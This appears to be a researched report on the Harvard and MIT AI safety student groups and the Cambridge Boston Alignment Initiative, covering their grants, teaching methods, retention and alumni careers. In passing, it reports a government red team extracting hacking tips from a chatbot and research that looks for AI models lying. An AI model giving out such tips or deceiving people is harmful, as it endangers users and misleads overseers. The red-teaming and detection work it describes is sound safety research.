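# Funding and results of university AI safety groups: HAIST, MAIA and CBAI

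## What are HAIST, MAIA and CBAI, and what did Open Philanthropy pay for?

The Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST), MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) are three organizations in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that prepare university students for work in AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of AI safety concerns alignment, the problem of getting these systems to pursue what their designers intend. HAIST and MAIA are student groups. CBAI is a nonprofit that receives grants for both groups and runs its own programs. All three began in 2022, and most of their known funding came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Its known awards to them between August 2022 and May 2025 total about $4.2 million.

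### One reading group becomes three organizations

Alexander Davies founded HAIST in the spring of 2022 while a Harvard undergraduate. Davies told The Harvard Crimson that the idea came from doing machine learning research and coming across the argument that increasingly powerful AI might seriously endanger humanity. Having lacked an intellectual community when first getting interested in the subject, Davies meant the group to be one.

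The Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST) announced itself three months after it started, as a research-focused club for undergraduates who might pursue careers in technical AI safety. It had a little over 15 active members, and the organizers wrote that nearly all of them were seriously considering such a career. The organizers said the club would not exist without Fiona Pollack, Trevor Levin and Nikola, and they thanked Juan Gil and Worldline for funding. Open Philanthropy therefore did not start HAIST, but it took an early interest in similar groups. A commenter under the announcement pointed readers to Open Philanthropy's application form and said it was keen to support AI safety student groups.

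In a joint update in late 2022, the organizers of the Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST) and MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) said that a single weekly reading group of about 15 Harvard and MIT students had grown into two large student organizations, one on each campus, in three months. The groups continued to work together closely, and according to MAIA, they hold a joint weekend retreat every semester for students, professors and professionals in the field.

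The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) followed on December 2, 2022. Its founding post names its four founders only as Kuhan, Trevor, Xander and Alexandra. The first three are Kuhan Jeyapragasan, Trevor Levin and Xander (Alexander) Davies, who were already helping to run the student groups. The founders said they wanted to increase the number of talented researchers working on AI risk by supporting research, outreach and infrastructure around Boston. They thought the area lacked, among other things, office space, advanced courses, community events and jobs, and they advertised full-time roles ranging from operations associate to co-director.

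The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) is a tax-exempt charity that supports the research and student fellowships of the Harvard and MIT groups. It holds large grants, signs leases and employs staff for both, which is awkward for a student club whose leaders graduate every year or two. The donation page of AISST, the Harvard group, lists CBAI as the group's host.

HAIST is now called the AI Safety Student Team (AISST). The name changed at some point between two grants. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative — Harvard AI Safety Team*, which records an award from November 2023, uses the old name, while Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative — Student AI Safety Groups*, which records one from October 2024, uses the new one. (Good Ventures is the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money.) The group's aims had also widened by then. In 2022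 it wanted undergraduates to consider technical careers. AI Safety Student Team's *Our Mission* gives the aim as reducing catastrophic risks from AI "through research, education, and capacity building", and describes the members as both policy and technical researchers.

### Why fund students?

Field-building is work meant to increase the number and skill of people in a field, as opposed to doing the field's research. Open Philanthropy files most of its field-building grants under capacity building, a program concerned with global catastrophic risks in general. The program's earlier name was "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", after the movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and the view that the far future matters greatly. Open Philanthropy described the work as mainly finding and supporting people who are, or could one day become, "helpful partners,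 critics, and grantees". Its *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* reports more than 1,310 grants and $500 million, so the awards to CBAI make up less than one percent of the program.

The argument for spending some of this money on students is roughly that AI safety has room for many more researchers, and that technical undergraduates have much of the background they need and have not yet settled on a career. If they learn about the problem early, alongside others who take it seriously, the argument goes, some will choose to work on it, and each may contribute decades of research. HAIST's organizers drew their plans as a funnel, with introductory courses at the wide end, machine learning training and supervised projects further down, and working safety researchers at the bottom. They also adapted their training to particular research jobs, because different jobs require different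 skills and credentials.

CBAI's founders also claimed that students can quickly start doing valuable work while they are still students. Anyone judging the grants can look for the results of research done during the program much sooner than for benefits from participants' later careers, which take years to appear. The career benefits also depend on the counterfactual effect, meaning the difference between what participants went on to do and what they would have done anyway, so a student who was already heading for a safety laboratory adds little to that effect.

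HAIST's organizers acknowledged that some students might learn about advanced AI from the club and then build harmful systems or speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as humans in all areas. They called this a serious risk and said they were working to reduce it.

### The grants

Open Philanthropy made its first known award for these groups in August 2022, before CBAI existed. It gave $250,000 to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports effective altruism groups, to rent and refurbish a temporary office for HAIST for one year. The award is easy to miss in a list of CBAI's grants because the money went to a different recipient. Open Philanthropy listed it under risks from advanced AI, not capacity building. The date comes from *Centre for Effective Altruism — Harvard AI Safety Office*, an entry in Longterm Wiki's online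 catalog of grants. No other award to the three organizations has a confirmed date in 2022.

Every later award in the table went to CBAI.

| Date | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | $250,000 | Temporary HAIST office for one year | Longterm Wiki |
| Probably early 2023 | $143,751 | Office rent for MAIA | Open Philanthropy |
| Probably early 2023 | $284,629 | Two grants for machine learning bootcamps in Berkeley and Cambridge, and a student research program at Harvard and MIT | Open Philanthropy |
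| Probably early 2023 | $387,741 | CBAI's outreach and education, including support for both student groups | Open Philanthropy |
| After February 2023 | $151,678 | Office lease for HAIST | Open Philanthropy |
| August 2023 | $38,220 | Workshop for university group organizers | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2023 | $550,000 | HAIST's education and outreach at Harvard | Good Ventures |
| December 2023 | $612,470 | MAIA's operating costs and office | Good Ventures |
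| December 2023 | $66,950 | Workshop for university group organizers | Open Philanthropy |
| After December 2023 | $78,000 | Workshop for university group organizers | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2024 | $1,170,000 | Operating costs of AISST and MAIA | Good Ventures |
| 2025 | $350,000 | CBAI's Summer Research Fellowship | Good Ventures |
| May 2025 | $140,000 | Three-day conference on AGI | Longterm Wiki |
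| **Total** | **$4,223,439** | | |

Some of these dates are inferences from Open Philanthropy's grant descriptions, which usually mention its previous support. The descriptions place the first two workshop grants in August and December 2023. They also mention support in February and March 2023, which fits the early CBAI awards but doesn't show which award came in which month.

Open Philanthropy earmarked about $2.88 million of the total for the two student groups: roughly $950,000 for the Harvard group, $756,000 for MAIA, and the $1.17 million they shared. The true figure is somewhat higher, since an unstated part of the $387,741 for outreach also supported them. The remaining $1.35 million or so paid for CBAI's own programs, the organizers' workshops and the conference.

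Grantable's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Inc*, a profile compiled from tax filings, lists the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, rather than Open Philanthropy, as CBAI's largest funder, with about $2.4 million over 2023 and 2024. The 2023 figure is $550,000, exactly the size of HAIST's grant from that November. The 2024 figure is $1,849,420, the exact sum of MAIA's $612,470, the $66,950 workshop grant and the $1,170,000 for both groups. The foundation was almost certainly passing on Open Philanthropy's grants, so adding its figures to the total would count the same money twice.

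The rest of the profile consists of grants from Good Ventures and from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, a related body. One of them, $180,000 for a cybersecurity bootcamp, matches no grant in the table, and including it would bring the total to about $4.4 million. Without it, the filings for the two years are within five percent of CBAI's awards in the table up to October 2024. The smaller entries do not match individually. For example, the filings list $173,400 for alignment bootcamps and $146,200 for a research program, while Open Philanthropy gave a combined $284,629 for similar purposes.

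CBAI probably still had a good part of its October 2024 grant at the end of that year. Grantable lists its revenue as $1.50 million in 2023 and $1.97 million in 2024, with expenses of about $1.1 million in each year. Its assets grew from $374,000 to $1.36 million, which is more than a year's spending at that rate. Results up to the end of 2024 are therefore better compared with roughly $2.2 million of CBAI spending, plus the first HAIST office, than with the full $4.2 million awarded. CBAI probably had few other large donors in those two years, since the grants traceable to Open Philanthropy and its affiliates about equal its whole revenue.

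### From rooms to research stipends

The early money went largely to office space. Three awards, totaling $545,000, paid only for offices, and MAIA's December 2023 grant also covered an office. HAIST's office opened in autumn 2022, and the organizers planned to open MAIA's in February 2023 because they had come to think that a good office improved attendance and atmosphere. Early money also paid for the bootcamps, which were short, intensive machine learning courses for people who wanted to work on alignment but lacked the engineering skills. CBAI modeled them on a curriculum by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

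From November 2023, the larger awards paid for operating costs and student programs. Three such grants make up $2.33 million, or 55 percent of the total. Open Philanthropy did not publish a breakdown of them, but the groups' activities in the autumn of 2022 suggest what such a budget has to cover. The groups provided food and printed readings for weekly meetings, held two retreats with 85 attendees in total, and ran a program that paired 20 students with research mentors. More than a dozen organizers each spent over ten hours a week on this work, and several did it nearly full time.

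The $183,000 organizer workshops were multi-day events for people running AI safety groups at universities in general, so the money helped other campuses more than Harvard or MIT.

By 2025 the emphasis had moved again, toward research by paid fellows and toward public discussion. The $350,000 for the Summer Research Fellowship supported participants who worked with established safety researchers and were expected to produce their own research. The conference grant went to an event that AISST members ran with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, for researchers, public intellectuals and policymakers. CBAI has since built much of its work around the fellowship. In *CBAI is hiring Research Managers*, it sought two staff for what it called a quickly expanding program, with mentors from local universities and from AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. *Summer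 Research Fellowship, AI Safety (Summer 2026)* offered nine weeks in Cambridge with a $10,000 stipend, weekday meals and free housing for those from elsewhere. The fellowship is closer to a paid research post than to the evening reading group of 2022, and it fits the founders' claim about what students can do now better than it fits the career funnel.

The conference grant of May 2025 is the latest award to CBAI with a known date. CBAI nonetheless advertised a fully funded program for the following summer, so it must have had reserves, newer grants or other donors.

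### The handover to Kairos

The Boston groups received unusually large sums. Most student groups that Open Philanthropy supported received small grants through its University Organizer Fellowship. Under Open Philanthropy's terms, the fellowship paid organizers for their time running a group and covered expenses such as food and supplies. By April 2024 Open Philanthropy had recommended about $5.87 million for fellows at universities including Brown and Boğaziçi, who ran effective altruism and rationality clubs as well as AI safety groups. By then, Harvard's and MIT's AI safety groups had received up to $1.7 million in earmarked grants, equal to as much as 29% of the fellowship total.

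Open Philanthropy phased out the small grants in 2025. On January 1, it stopped paying stipends to undergraduate organizers, though graduate students could still apply, and it directed effective altruism groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism instead. In July, it closed the university group program and passed the funding of most university AI safety groups to Kairos, an AI safety field-building nonprofit. Open Philanthropy explained that it prefers to hand off small-grant programs when it can, that there had been no clear candidate to take over this one before, and that organizers benefit from more active support than it had been able to give. It added that the decision reflected no change in its view that the work of student groups is "extremely impactful."

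Kairos had already received an Open Philanthropy award of $886,285 in October 2024 for advising, workshops, residencies and mentorship for AI safety groups, according to Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project — AI Safety University Group Support*. *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) presented a single program that combined this kind of help with funding, replacing both the University Organizer Fellowship and Kairos's own mentoring scheme. Each group first receives $500, then longer-term funding based on a budget that its organizers draft with an experienced mentor. Groups that don't need mentoring can apply for funding alone. Kairos promised about as much funding as groups would have received before, with a broadly similar bar for entry. Groups without their own legal entity receive the money on a spending-capped card through a fiscal sponsor, whereas Open Philanthropy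 had paid organizers directly.

Open Philanthropy wrote that it was handing over "most" AI safety groups but did not name the exceptions. The program it closed had made small grants to organizers. AISST and MAIA had been drawing on seven-figure support through CBAI, and Open Philanthropy did not mention grants of that kind in the announcement.

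## What did the organizers try in 2022, and what did they say worked?

HAIST's organizers described their methods in two 2022 posts, one announcing the club and one after the autumn semester. They intended both partly as advice for other campuses. They counted applicants and attendance and ran one pair of surveys, but their explanations of the results were mostly their own impressions.

### The first semester

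In spring 2022 HAIST was essentially a weekly dinner with reading. Its 15 or so members met on Mondays from 5:30 to 7:30 and spent about half the time silently reading alignment research, usually on paper, before discussing it. Nobody had to prepare, which the organizers thought made meetings easier to attend and plan, and everyone in the discussion had done the reading. They thought the choice of texts mattered less than getting people together to learn something, though they doubted the format would have worked without a few members who already knew the field.

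The club admitted people who were considering a career in alignment, and the organizers recommended that other groups set a similar bar, even if that meant starting with about five people. Members arrived with very different levels of knowledge, but this caused little trouble because the experienced ones also learned from explaining things. The organizers guessed that a fair amount of their success came from small things, such as good food, a fancy room and a personal message to members before most meetings.

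HAIST presented AI safety mainly as a set of interesting research problems. Its website had a lot about research and little about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. The organizers hoped to attract people with varied motives. They also thought that doing research would help members find jobs and would be better for morale than only talking about frightening possibilities.

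The club's first semester followed a full semester of outreach on existential risk, which included reading groups, weekly dinners and free copies of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on the subject. The organizers then emailed people they knew to be interested in AI safety, and nearly all of them joined. They credited the earlier outreach with much of the club's success. The first semester is therefore decent evidence that the format suited students who were already interested, but it only weakly supports the idea that the research pitch could attract anyone else.

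### Autumn 2022 in numbers

For the autumn, the organizers planned an introductory course, training in machine learning engineering and small research projects. The course, or intro fellowship, ended up taking most of their attention. According to the Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment update, over 230 people applied, including more strong applicants than the organizers had expected, and about 130 enrolled in 13 weekly groups.

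About 60 participants, or roughly 46 percent, were still attending when the organizers wrote the update. The two AI governance groups kept 14 of their 15 participants, or 93 percent. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that governance was taught better. One commenter suspected that the governance students were already committed to the subject, and wondered whether ten people per group had been too many for the main course. The governance groups averaged seven or eight.

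In a later post, *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups* (January 2023), the organizers gave a different figure for the main course. They put attrition at around 40 percent, so about 60 percent stayed. This figure most likely covers only the Harvard groups, since the post discusses HAIST's survey results and the organizers had said that MIT lost significantly more people. If so, and if the two campuses enrolled similar numbers, MAIA kept only about a third of its participants.

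The same post contains the only survey results. Participants in HAIST's groups rated the program 8.6 out of 10. The organizers also asked participants to what extent they were considering a career in AI safety, and the average answer rose from 4.7 before the program to 7.4 after it. The organizers warned that selection probably explained part of the rise, because only about 45 percent of people answered the first survey and 65 percent the second.

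Selection could explain much of the increase. If the 65 percent refers to people who finished, only about 39 of every 100 starters answered the second survey. The reported averages could arise without anyone's interest changing if those 39 people had started at an average of 7.4 and the other 61 at about 3.0. Such a clean split is unlikely, so the course probably made some participants more interested. Working out how much would require comparing each person's two answers.

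The organizers thought their two retreats, which included guests from AI companies and safety organizations, were unusually effective. Several participants at each retreat said they had become significantly more likely to pursue alignment or a related career, but the organizers did not count these participants or check what they went on to do.

Together, the organizers worked at least 120 hours a week, the equivalent of three full-time jobs. They advised smaller groups to get one or two core programs right before adding others.

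### What the organizers credited

The organizers argued in most detail for doing the reading in meetings. They based their course on AGI Safety Fundamentals, a curriculum by Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI. The curriculum normally ran for seven weeks, with 90-minute meetings and reading at home. HAIST and MAIA extended it to ten weeks, with two-hour meetings where they provided food and participants did all the reading. Participants read one text, discussed it and went on to the next.

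The organizers thought reading during the session worked because participants no longer rushed through the texts beforehand and still remembered them when the discussion began. Participants could also ask a facilitator about anything that confused them, and switching between reading and talking seemed to keep them alert. Sam Marks, who organized the autumn course, and Alexander Davies judged that comprehension, discussion and energy had all improved since spring 2022, when HAIST ran the same curriculum with take-home reading. The comparison is loose because the participants were different and HAIST had opened its office in between.

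The format had drawbacks. Slower readers took about one and a half times as long as faster ones, so HAIST printed extra texts for those who finished early. Facilitators also had to cut off good discussions to leave time for the remaining texts. The organizers replaced weak texts during the semester, using the groups that met early in the week to test texts for the later groups. Sometimes they gave different groups different texts to see which worked better.

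All but one of the facilitators had done research on their group's topic, and most were PhD students. The organizers, who had recruited most facilitators over the summer, thought this experience improved the teaching and made the program more credible. Other campuses would find this hard to copy. An organizer from the University of Southern California commented that nobody in the new group there had comparable research experience.

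The organizers said HAIST's office led to many more encounters between newcomers and members than would otherwise have happened, made meetings simpler to run and gave them a professional feel. MAIA had no office and met in classrooms across the MIT campus, and the organizers believed it suffered substantially as a result. But they listed other possible reasons for MIT's higher dropout rate, including a later start, fewer friends taking the course together and a dislike of reading groups among MIT students. Because the comparison involves only two campuses, which differed in several ways, it is impossible to tell how much the office mattered. Open Philanthropy nevertheless later paid for an office at MIT.

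To recruit students, the organizers advertised through advanced computer science and mathematics classes and asked well-connected students to message their friends. They thought a friend's recommendation would reach people with the right background better than a general announcement. They continued to present alignment as an interesting technical problem that was also very important. The number of applicants suggests that these methods worked together, but not how much the pitch, the personal messages or the mailing lists each contributed. Technical interest alone didn't always attract newcomers. MAIA started a reading group on the science of deep learning partly to attract new people, but it had about eight active participants and turned out to be more useful to experienced members.

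The organizers also paid special attention to students who had both technical skill and strong interest, and introduced them to professional researchers. Newer students often told the organizers that these conversations had been very important in getting them more involved. The *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* similarly recommends that organizers spend much of their time on the most promising participants and hold more one-to-one meetings.

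### What went wrong

The introductory course succeeded, but the groups offered too little for students who already knew the material. Most full members were too busy for the research program, and few had the background to lead a course group, so they had little beyond weekly meetings and the retreats. MAIA did not start advanced meetings until late in the term, and the organizers thought this had prevented the kind of community that formed at Harvard. They also admitted that they managed tasks poorly and sometimes did not know who was doing what.

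The research program started in late October, and most of its 20 students did little research. In the comments, one organizer guessed that there were six to ten projects with one to three students each, and that almost none of the students had done research before. The organizer thought the projects were mostly valuable as training, except for a few in which a student was effectively helping a mentor with work the mentor was already doing full-time. The organizer had told students on some projects from the start that their results would probably not be useful for alignment.

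This was a poor first test of the claim CBAI's founders made that same December, that students can quickly do valuable work, and the late start also made it an unfair one. The organizer still thought research was the best use of a technically skilled student's time after the course, ahead of further machine learning training, reading groups and outreach. But the organizer advised groups without experienced mentors to teach machine learning instead, because it seemed almost as valuable and much easier to do well, and a badly supervised project might put students off AI safety altogether.

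Many participants said their favorite part of the course was recent interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of neural networks. The course covered it in weeks seven and eight, after many other participants had left, and the organizers planned to teach technical material earlier. This feedback came from people who had stayed long enough to see the research, so it's unclear whether teaching it earlier would have kept the others.

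The organizer in the comments also defended the existing order, on the grounds that a course on AI attracts people who don't much care about safety, and opening with several weeks on safety lets them leave before the technical material. This matters to anyone worried about training people who will go on to make AI more capable. It also makes the 46 percent retention rate hard to judge, because the organizers may have been content to lose some of the people who left.

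### How other organizers voted

In August 2024, around 15 organizers at OASIS 3.0, a workshop for people who run AI safety groups, voted on 21 claims about running them. Not everyone voted on every claim, and some votes counted as half. The table compares several of the results with what HAIST and MAIA did in 2022.

| Claim | Agree | Disagree | HAIST and MAIA in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants should do the reading in sessions | 9 | 2 | Did this |
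| Intro courses should be selective, for example accepting under half of applicants | 9 | 2 | Enrolled more than half |
| Advertising should explicitly mention catastrophic risk | 9 | 0.5 | Emphasized technical interest |
| Research projects are generally good after the intro course | 7 | 5 | Ran a small program, late |
| Groups should select for talent over motivation | 3 | 9 | Looked for both |
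| Even intro courses should include hands-on work such as coding | 2.5 | 7 | Reading and discussion only |
| Groups should hold social events every week or two | All | None | Weekly at HAIST's office |

The vote supports HAIST's view that participants should do the reading in sessions, but some of the voters may have learned the practice from HAIST and MAIA, which had been publicly recommending it since January 2023. Most of the organizers with the strongest opinions favored reading in sessions, yet a large share of groups, perhaps most, still assigned it at home. Nobody voted on whether groups need an office or facilitators with research experience, which are probably the hardest of HAIST's practices to copy.

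The two Boston groups together were less selective than the voters recommended. HAIST alone may have been more selective, since its organizers later listed a high admissions bar among the reasons its groups went well. A selective course tends to have better retention and more enthusiastic graduates even if it teaches them nothing, so organizers can easily overestimate the course's effect.

The vote on advertising fits less well with HAIST's approach. The voters wanted groups to be open about catastrophic risk, but they also voted 8 to 3.5 against the claim that outreach should be as truthful as possible even if it sounded gloomy about the future. HAIST taught the risks in its course, so it differed from the voters mainly in what it put first.

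The split over research projects matches HAIST's experience. Groups that had tried their own research had mixed success at best, and organizers generally agreed that groups should refer members to outside mentoring programs such as MATS and SPAR. Some argued that universities often offer undergraduates a better first research job.

Advice from the next workshop, OASIS 4.0, moved further away from the large introductory course. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* recommends prioritizing graduate students and skilled researchers who could contribute within two or three years, through selective training and small gatherings. The reasoning is that a first-year undergraduate may not have time to become a researcher if very capable AI arrives soon. HAIST and MAIA attracted graduate students and postdocs in 2022, but most organizers in 2024 found this hard.

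### What the groups kept

The Boston course soon became smaller. In March 2023, The Harvard Crimson reported that HAIST had 35 members from Harvard and MIT and a fellowship of roughly 50 others. AISST's spring 2024 course page, *Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, describes eight weekly two-hour meetings with a meal and no outside work. By then, AISST had been accepting about half of more than a hundred applicants each semester. The spring 2026 page, *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, describes the same format. Facilitators still needed research experience, but they now included senior undergraduates, which makes the course easier to staff than one that relies on PhD students.

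AISST also now offers more to established members, an area the organizers had neglected in 2022. It generally expects applicants for membership to have finished an introductory course. Members get weekly research discussions, frequent talks, a weekend workshop every semester and 24-hour access to an office. MIT AI Alignment also gives its members 24-hour access to an office, along with free computing resources, and teaches its own eight-week course in two-hour sessions with food.

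In 2023 the organizers said they didn't know whether reading during meetings would work online. In 2025, AISST's *Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowships in Boston and Online* offered two-hour meetings with reading included for groups in Cambridge, while online groups met for one hour and did about an hour of reading beforehand.

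## What have the groups and their members produced since?

The groups have grown, their members have published dozens of papers, and several early organizers now hold senior jobs in AI safety. The groups' influence on these results is hard to measure because some members were already researchers when they joined.

### Members and papers

The Harvard group grew from 35 members in March 2023 to about 60 undergraduate and graduate students a year later, according to Harvard Magazine's *Strategic Planning*. In 2026, MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) reports more than 300 active members, more than 1,300 people in its Slack workspace, and 43 papers by members and alumni.

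MAIA doesn't define an active member. According to MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved*, students from other universities and independent researchers can join if they are in the Boston area. Applicants must have finished the introductory course or have similar experience, and the executive board reviews each application. So the 300 are not all MIT students, and some may also belong to AISST. The Slack figure is less informative, since people can join the workspace without taking part in anything else.

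The paper count includes alumni, so it may cover work done at a company or another university long after people left MAIA. MAIA gives the total but doesn't list the titles. AISST claimed more than half as many works for a single summer, which probably reflects differences in how the two groups count more than differences in productivity.

### AISST's summer of 2024

*AISST's 2024 Summer in Research* (AI Safety Student Team, 2024) reports that members had released "over 24" technical papers and governance works since June 1 of that year, and it describes 25.

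Rowan Wang, an undergraduate in the class of 2027, contributed to a paper on "circuit breakers", a way to stop language models from producing harmful answers. A circuit breaker responds to patterns inside the model that accompany harmful output, and diverts the rest of the answer in a harmless direction. Defenses that look for harmful requests, by contrast, can miss a request in unfamiliar wording. Wang also worked on a follow-up project about safeguards that survive deliberate retraining, which matter for models that anyone can download and modify.

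Oam Patel, who had organized the 2022 research program, contributed to a paper showing that chatbots form an internal estimate of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The researchers could change this estimate directly. When they set it to low socioeconomic status, the chatbot recommended cheap flights more often for the same question.

In governance, Carson Ezell was a first author of a paper on AI audits. It argued that auditors can't establish whether a system is safe just by sending it inputs and reading its outputs, and that they also need access to its internal workings and to information about its training.

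Undergraduates worked on eight of the 25 items, and members who had just graduated from Harvard College worked on another three. Five came from current or recent PhD students. Each of the other nine involved Samuel Marks, by then a researcher at Anthropic, or Claudio Mayrink Verdun, a Harvard postdoc, or both.

Three of Mayrink Verdun's papers were about MRI scanning. One of them, on how to calculate the uncertainty of each pixel in a scan, won the best student paper award at a leading signal processing conference, but it has little to do with AISST's aim of reducing catastrophic risks from AI. A fourth paper was about fair representation in image searches.

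Members also did much of the work at other institutions. Nikola Jurković, then AISST's deputy director, contributed to one item while interning at METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI systems can do. Luke Bailey, one of the new graduates, worked with researchers at Stanford and Berkeley. Papers released in June were probably mostly finished before the summer.

The total of 25 therefore covers what AISST's members published, wherever they did the work. The 11 items by undergraduates and new graduates better show what students achieved, though AISST doesn't say how much it helped with each one. It says many members arrived "equipped to contribute", while others learned through its courses and training.

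The student papers give some support to the claim by CBAI's founders that students can quickly do valuable work. Wang was contributing to a major paper about a year into college, but as part of a larger research team, and a strong student can often find such a team without a club. For example, Naomi Bashkansky, who ran AISST's technical programs, worked with a Harvard professor and a graduate student to study how chatbots gradually stop following instructions. HAIST also had its own projects, and in 2023 The Harvard Crimson described one on detecting unusual behavior by AI systems and another on finding which parts of a system cause a particular behavior.

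### Where the organizers went

Alexander (Xander) Davies, HAIST's founder, now leads the red team at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Red teams attack a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the team had recently taken about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The institute shares such results with the companies so they can fix the problems. Davies chose the job over one at a technology company in San Francisco and is also studying for a doctorate at Oxford, according to *Xander Davies*, a profile by the mentoring program MATS. He was already worried about advanced AI before starting HAIST, so the group didn't cause that interest, though running it may have helped his career.

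Sam Marks had also entered the field before organizing the large introductory course of autumn 2022. Marks was publishing posts on alignment by April 2022, during HAIST's first semester, and MATS's *Sam Marks* lists Marks in the program's summer 2022 cohort. HAIST may have had some influence that spring, but by autumn Marks and most of the course's other facilitators were bringing research experience to the group. Marks received a Harvard doctorate in pure mathematics in May 2023 and then studied the inner workings of language models as a postdoc at Northeastern University. Marks now leads a team at Anthropic. According to MATS's *Samuel Marks*, the team looks for suspicious reasoning inside AI systems, such as signs that a model is lying when its answers don't reveal it.

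The best evidence that a group changed someone's career concerns Gabriel Wu. Wu told Harvard Magazine about a 2023 conversation with Bashkansky, when Wu expected to go into academia and couldn't imagine changing course. Bashkansky replied that Wu had a duty to work on AI safety, as one of the few people able to make a difference. Wu later directed AISST and, according to MATS, is now an alignment researcher at OpenAI. This is one person's recollection, and Wu was already a member at the time, but it is unusually useful because Wu said what the alternative had been.

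Jurković later joined METR's technical staff. METR's *Nikola Jurkovic* lists work on running evaluations, ways AI could cause harm, and forecasting. The earlier internship at METR probably helped Jurković get the job more directly than anything AISST did, although AISST may have helped Jurković get the internship.

Two organizers went to work for the funder, Open Philanthropy. Trevor Levin, one of CBAI's founders, joined in June 2023 and is now a program officer for AI governance and policy, according to Coefficient Giving's *Trevor Levin*. Levin had earlier been a summer research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Max Nadeau, HAIST's deputy director in early 2023, joined that October and now works on technical AI safety, according to Coefficient Giving's *Max Nadeau*.

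Both had therefore joined before the larger awards began in November 2023. They work outside the capacity building program, and their profiles don't mention any role in CBAI's grants. But the funder now employs two people who helped build the groups it funded, so its good opinion of those groups is not fully independent.

The later careers of Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who organized the 2022 retreats with Levin, and of Alexandra, CBAI's fourth founder, are harder to trace.

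### CBAI's paid fellowships

The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) launched its paid research fellowship in the summer of 2025. In a 2026 job advertisement, *Research Manager, AI Safety*, CBAI credits the first fellows with a spotlight paper at an interpretability workshop at NeurIPS and with papers accepted at ICLR, both leading machine learning conferences. By then, some fellows had joined Redwood Research or Goodfire, an interpretability company.

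An earlier announcement, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's *Apply Now CBAI Spring Research Fellowship in AI Safety*, adds that fellows had set up their own research group and presented reports to policymakers in Washington. It also says fellows had gone on to Constellation, an AI safety research center in Berkeley, but does not mention Redwood.

These are good results for a new program, but CBAI published them to attract applicants and gave no totals for fellows, papers or jobs. In the announcement, CBAI wrote only that fellows had been "accepted into NeurIPS", whereas the job advertisement specifies a workshop. Workshops at such conferences are usually much easier to get into than the main conference.

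About half of the first fellows received funding to continue for another one to four months. CBAI evidently thought their projects deserved more time, and a summer may often be too short for a research project.

The next round ran for ten weeks from February 2026 and had room for 15 fellows. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) offered each fellow an $8,000 stipend, housing, weekday meals and up to $10,000 of computing. Mentors met fellows for one or two hours a week, and CBAI's research managers also supervised them. This should avoid the main problems of the 2022 research program.

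CBAI planned to run fellowships in the fall, spring and summer, double the number of fellows and quadruple its staff. It offered research managers $100,000 to $145,000 a year and told applicants it would judge them by their fellows' papers, jobs and career progress. Listings on Built In's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* page show it was also recruiting a manager for fellows in AI and biosecurity, a subject well outside the founders' original plan.

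The fellowship's results are weak evidence about the student groups. The summer 2026 program was open to undergraduates, graduate students, postdocs and recent graduates, and applicants did not have to study at Harvard or MIT. Applicants for the spring program had to pass two interviews and sometimes a test task, so CBAI chose people who might well have published or found a research job without the fellowship.

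The programs share people and space. Fellows could work alongside AISST and MAIA members and attend joint events. Claudio Mayrink Verdun is a research manager at CBAI, leads technical development at AISST and teaches a machine learning course at MAIA, according to Mayrink Verdun's *mentorship* page. Counting Mayrink Verdun's papers as AISST's output would be misleading, but AISST's students benefit from having an experienced researcher teach them.

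### One student at the 2026 workshop

In *Are we cooked?* (2026), a Carnegie Mellon University student described the joint MAIA and AISST workshop of late March 2026. The student already belonged to an AI safety club and planned an academic career. In views written down on the flight there, the student still doubted that AI would end the world within five years, distrusted AI companies, and wondered whether regulating AI or shutting it down might be easier than aligning it.

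Most of the speakers came from companies and nonprofits, including Anthropic, METR and Redwood Research, and only one from academia. In one session, an Anthropic employee asked the audience to estimate the chance that AI would kill more than a billion people under various conditions, such as different kinds of regulation. In many of the talks, the speakers assumed that AI might automate research within two or three years. The student discussed the subject for two days, and on one of them kept going until five in the morning.

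By the end, the student thought there were real reasons to expect AI to automate research soon, and had become less hostile to working at companies like OpenAI. The student was also considering a job in industry or at a nonprofit before starting a doctorate, partly on the advice of David Bau, an interpretability professor who had supervised Marks. Bau recommended delaying the doctorate until the student had something they felt a need to teach others.

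The student's main plan was still to go to graduate school and build a strong foundation in computer science and mathematics, but the student also wanted to do more outside research in the meantime. The student still favored strong regulation and was surprised that many researchers who expected superintelligence soon agreed. The student had the impression that some of them simply thought regulation was unrealistic. The student also still believed that the community paid too little attention to dangers from AI systems short of superintelligence.

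The account describes a smaller change than the organizers reported after their 2022 retreats. The student was already involved in AI safety, and wrote too soon afterward to know whether the change would last. The student also felt alone for a couple of days after returning, a downside the organizers' reports don't mention, and learned that others had felt the same after similar workshops.

### No full count of alumni

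None of the three organizations appears to have published a full count of where its alumni went. MIT AI Alignment comes closest. It says its members and alumni have gone on to OpenAI, Anthropic, METR, Redwood Research, the AI Futures Project and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but not how many went to each or how many left the field.

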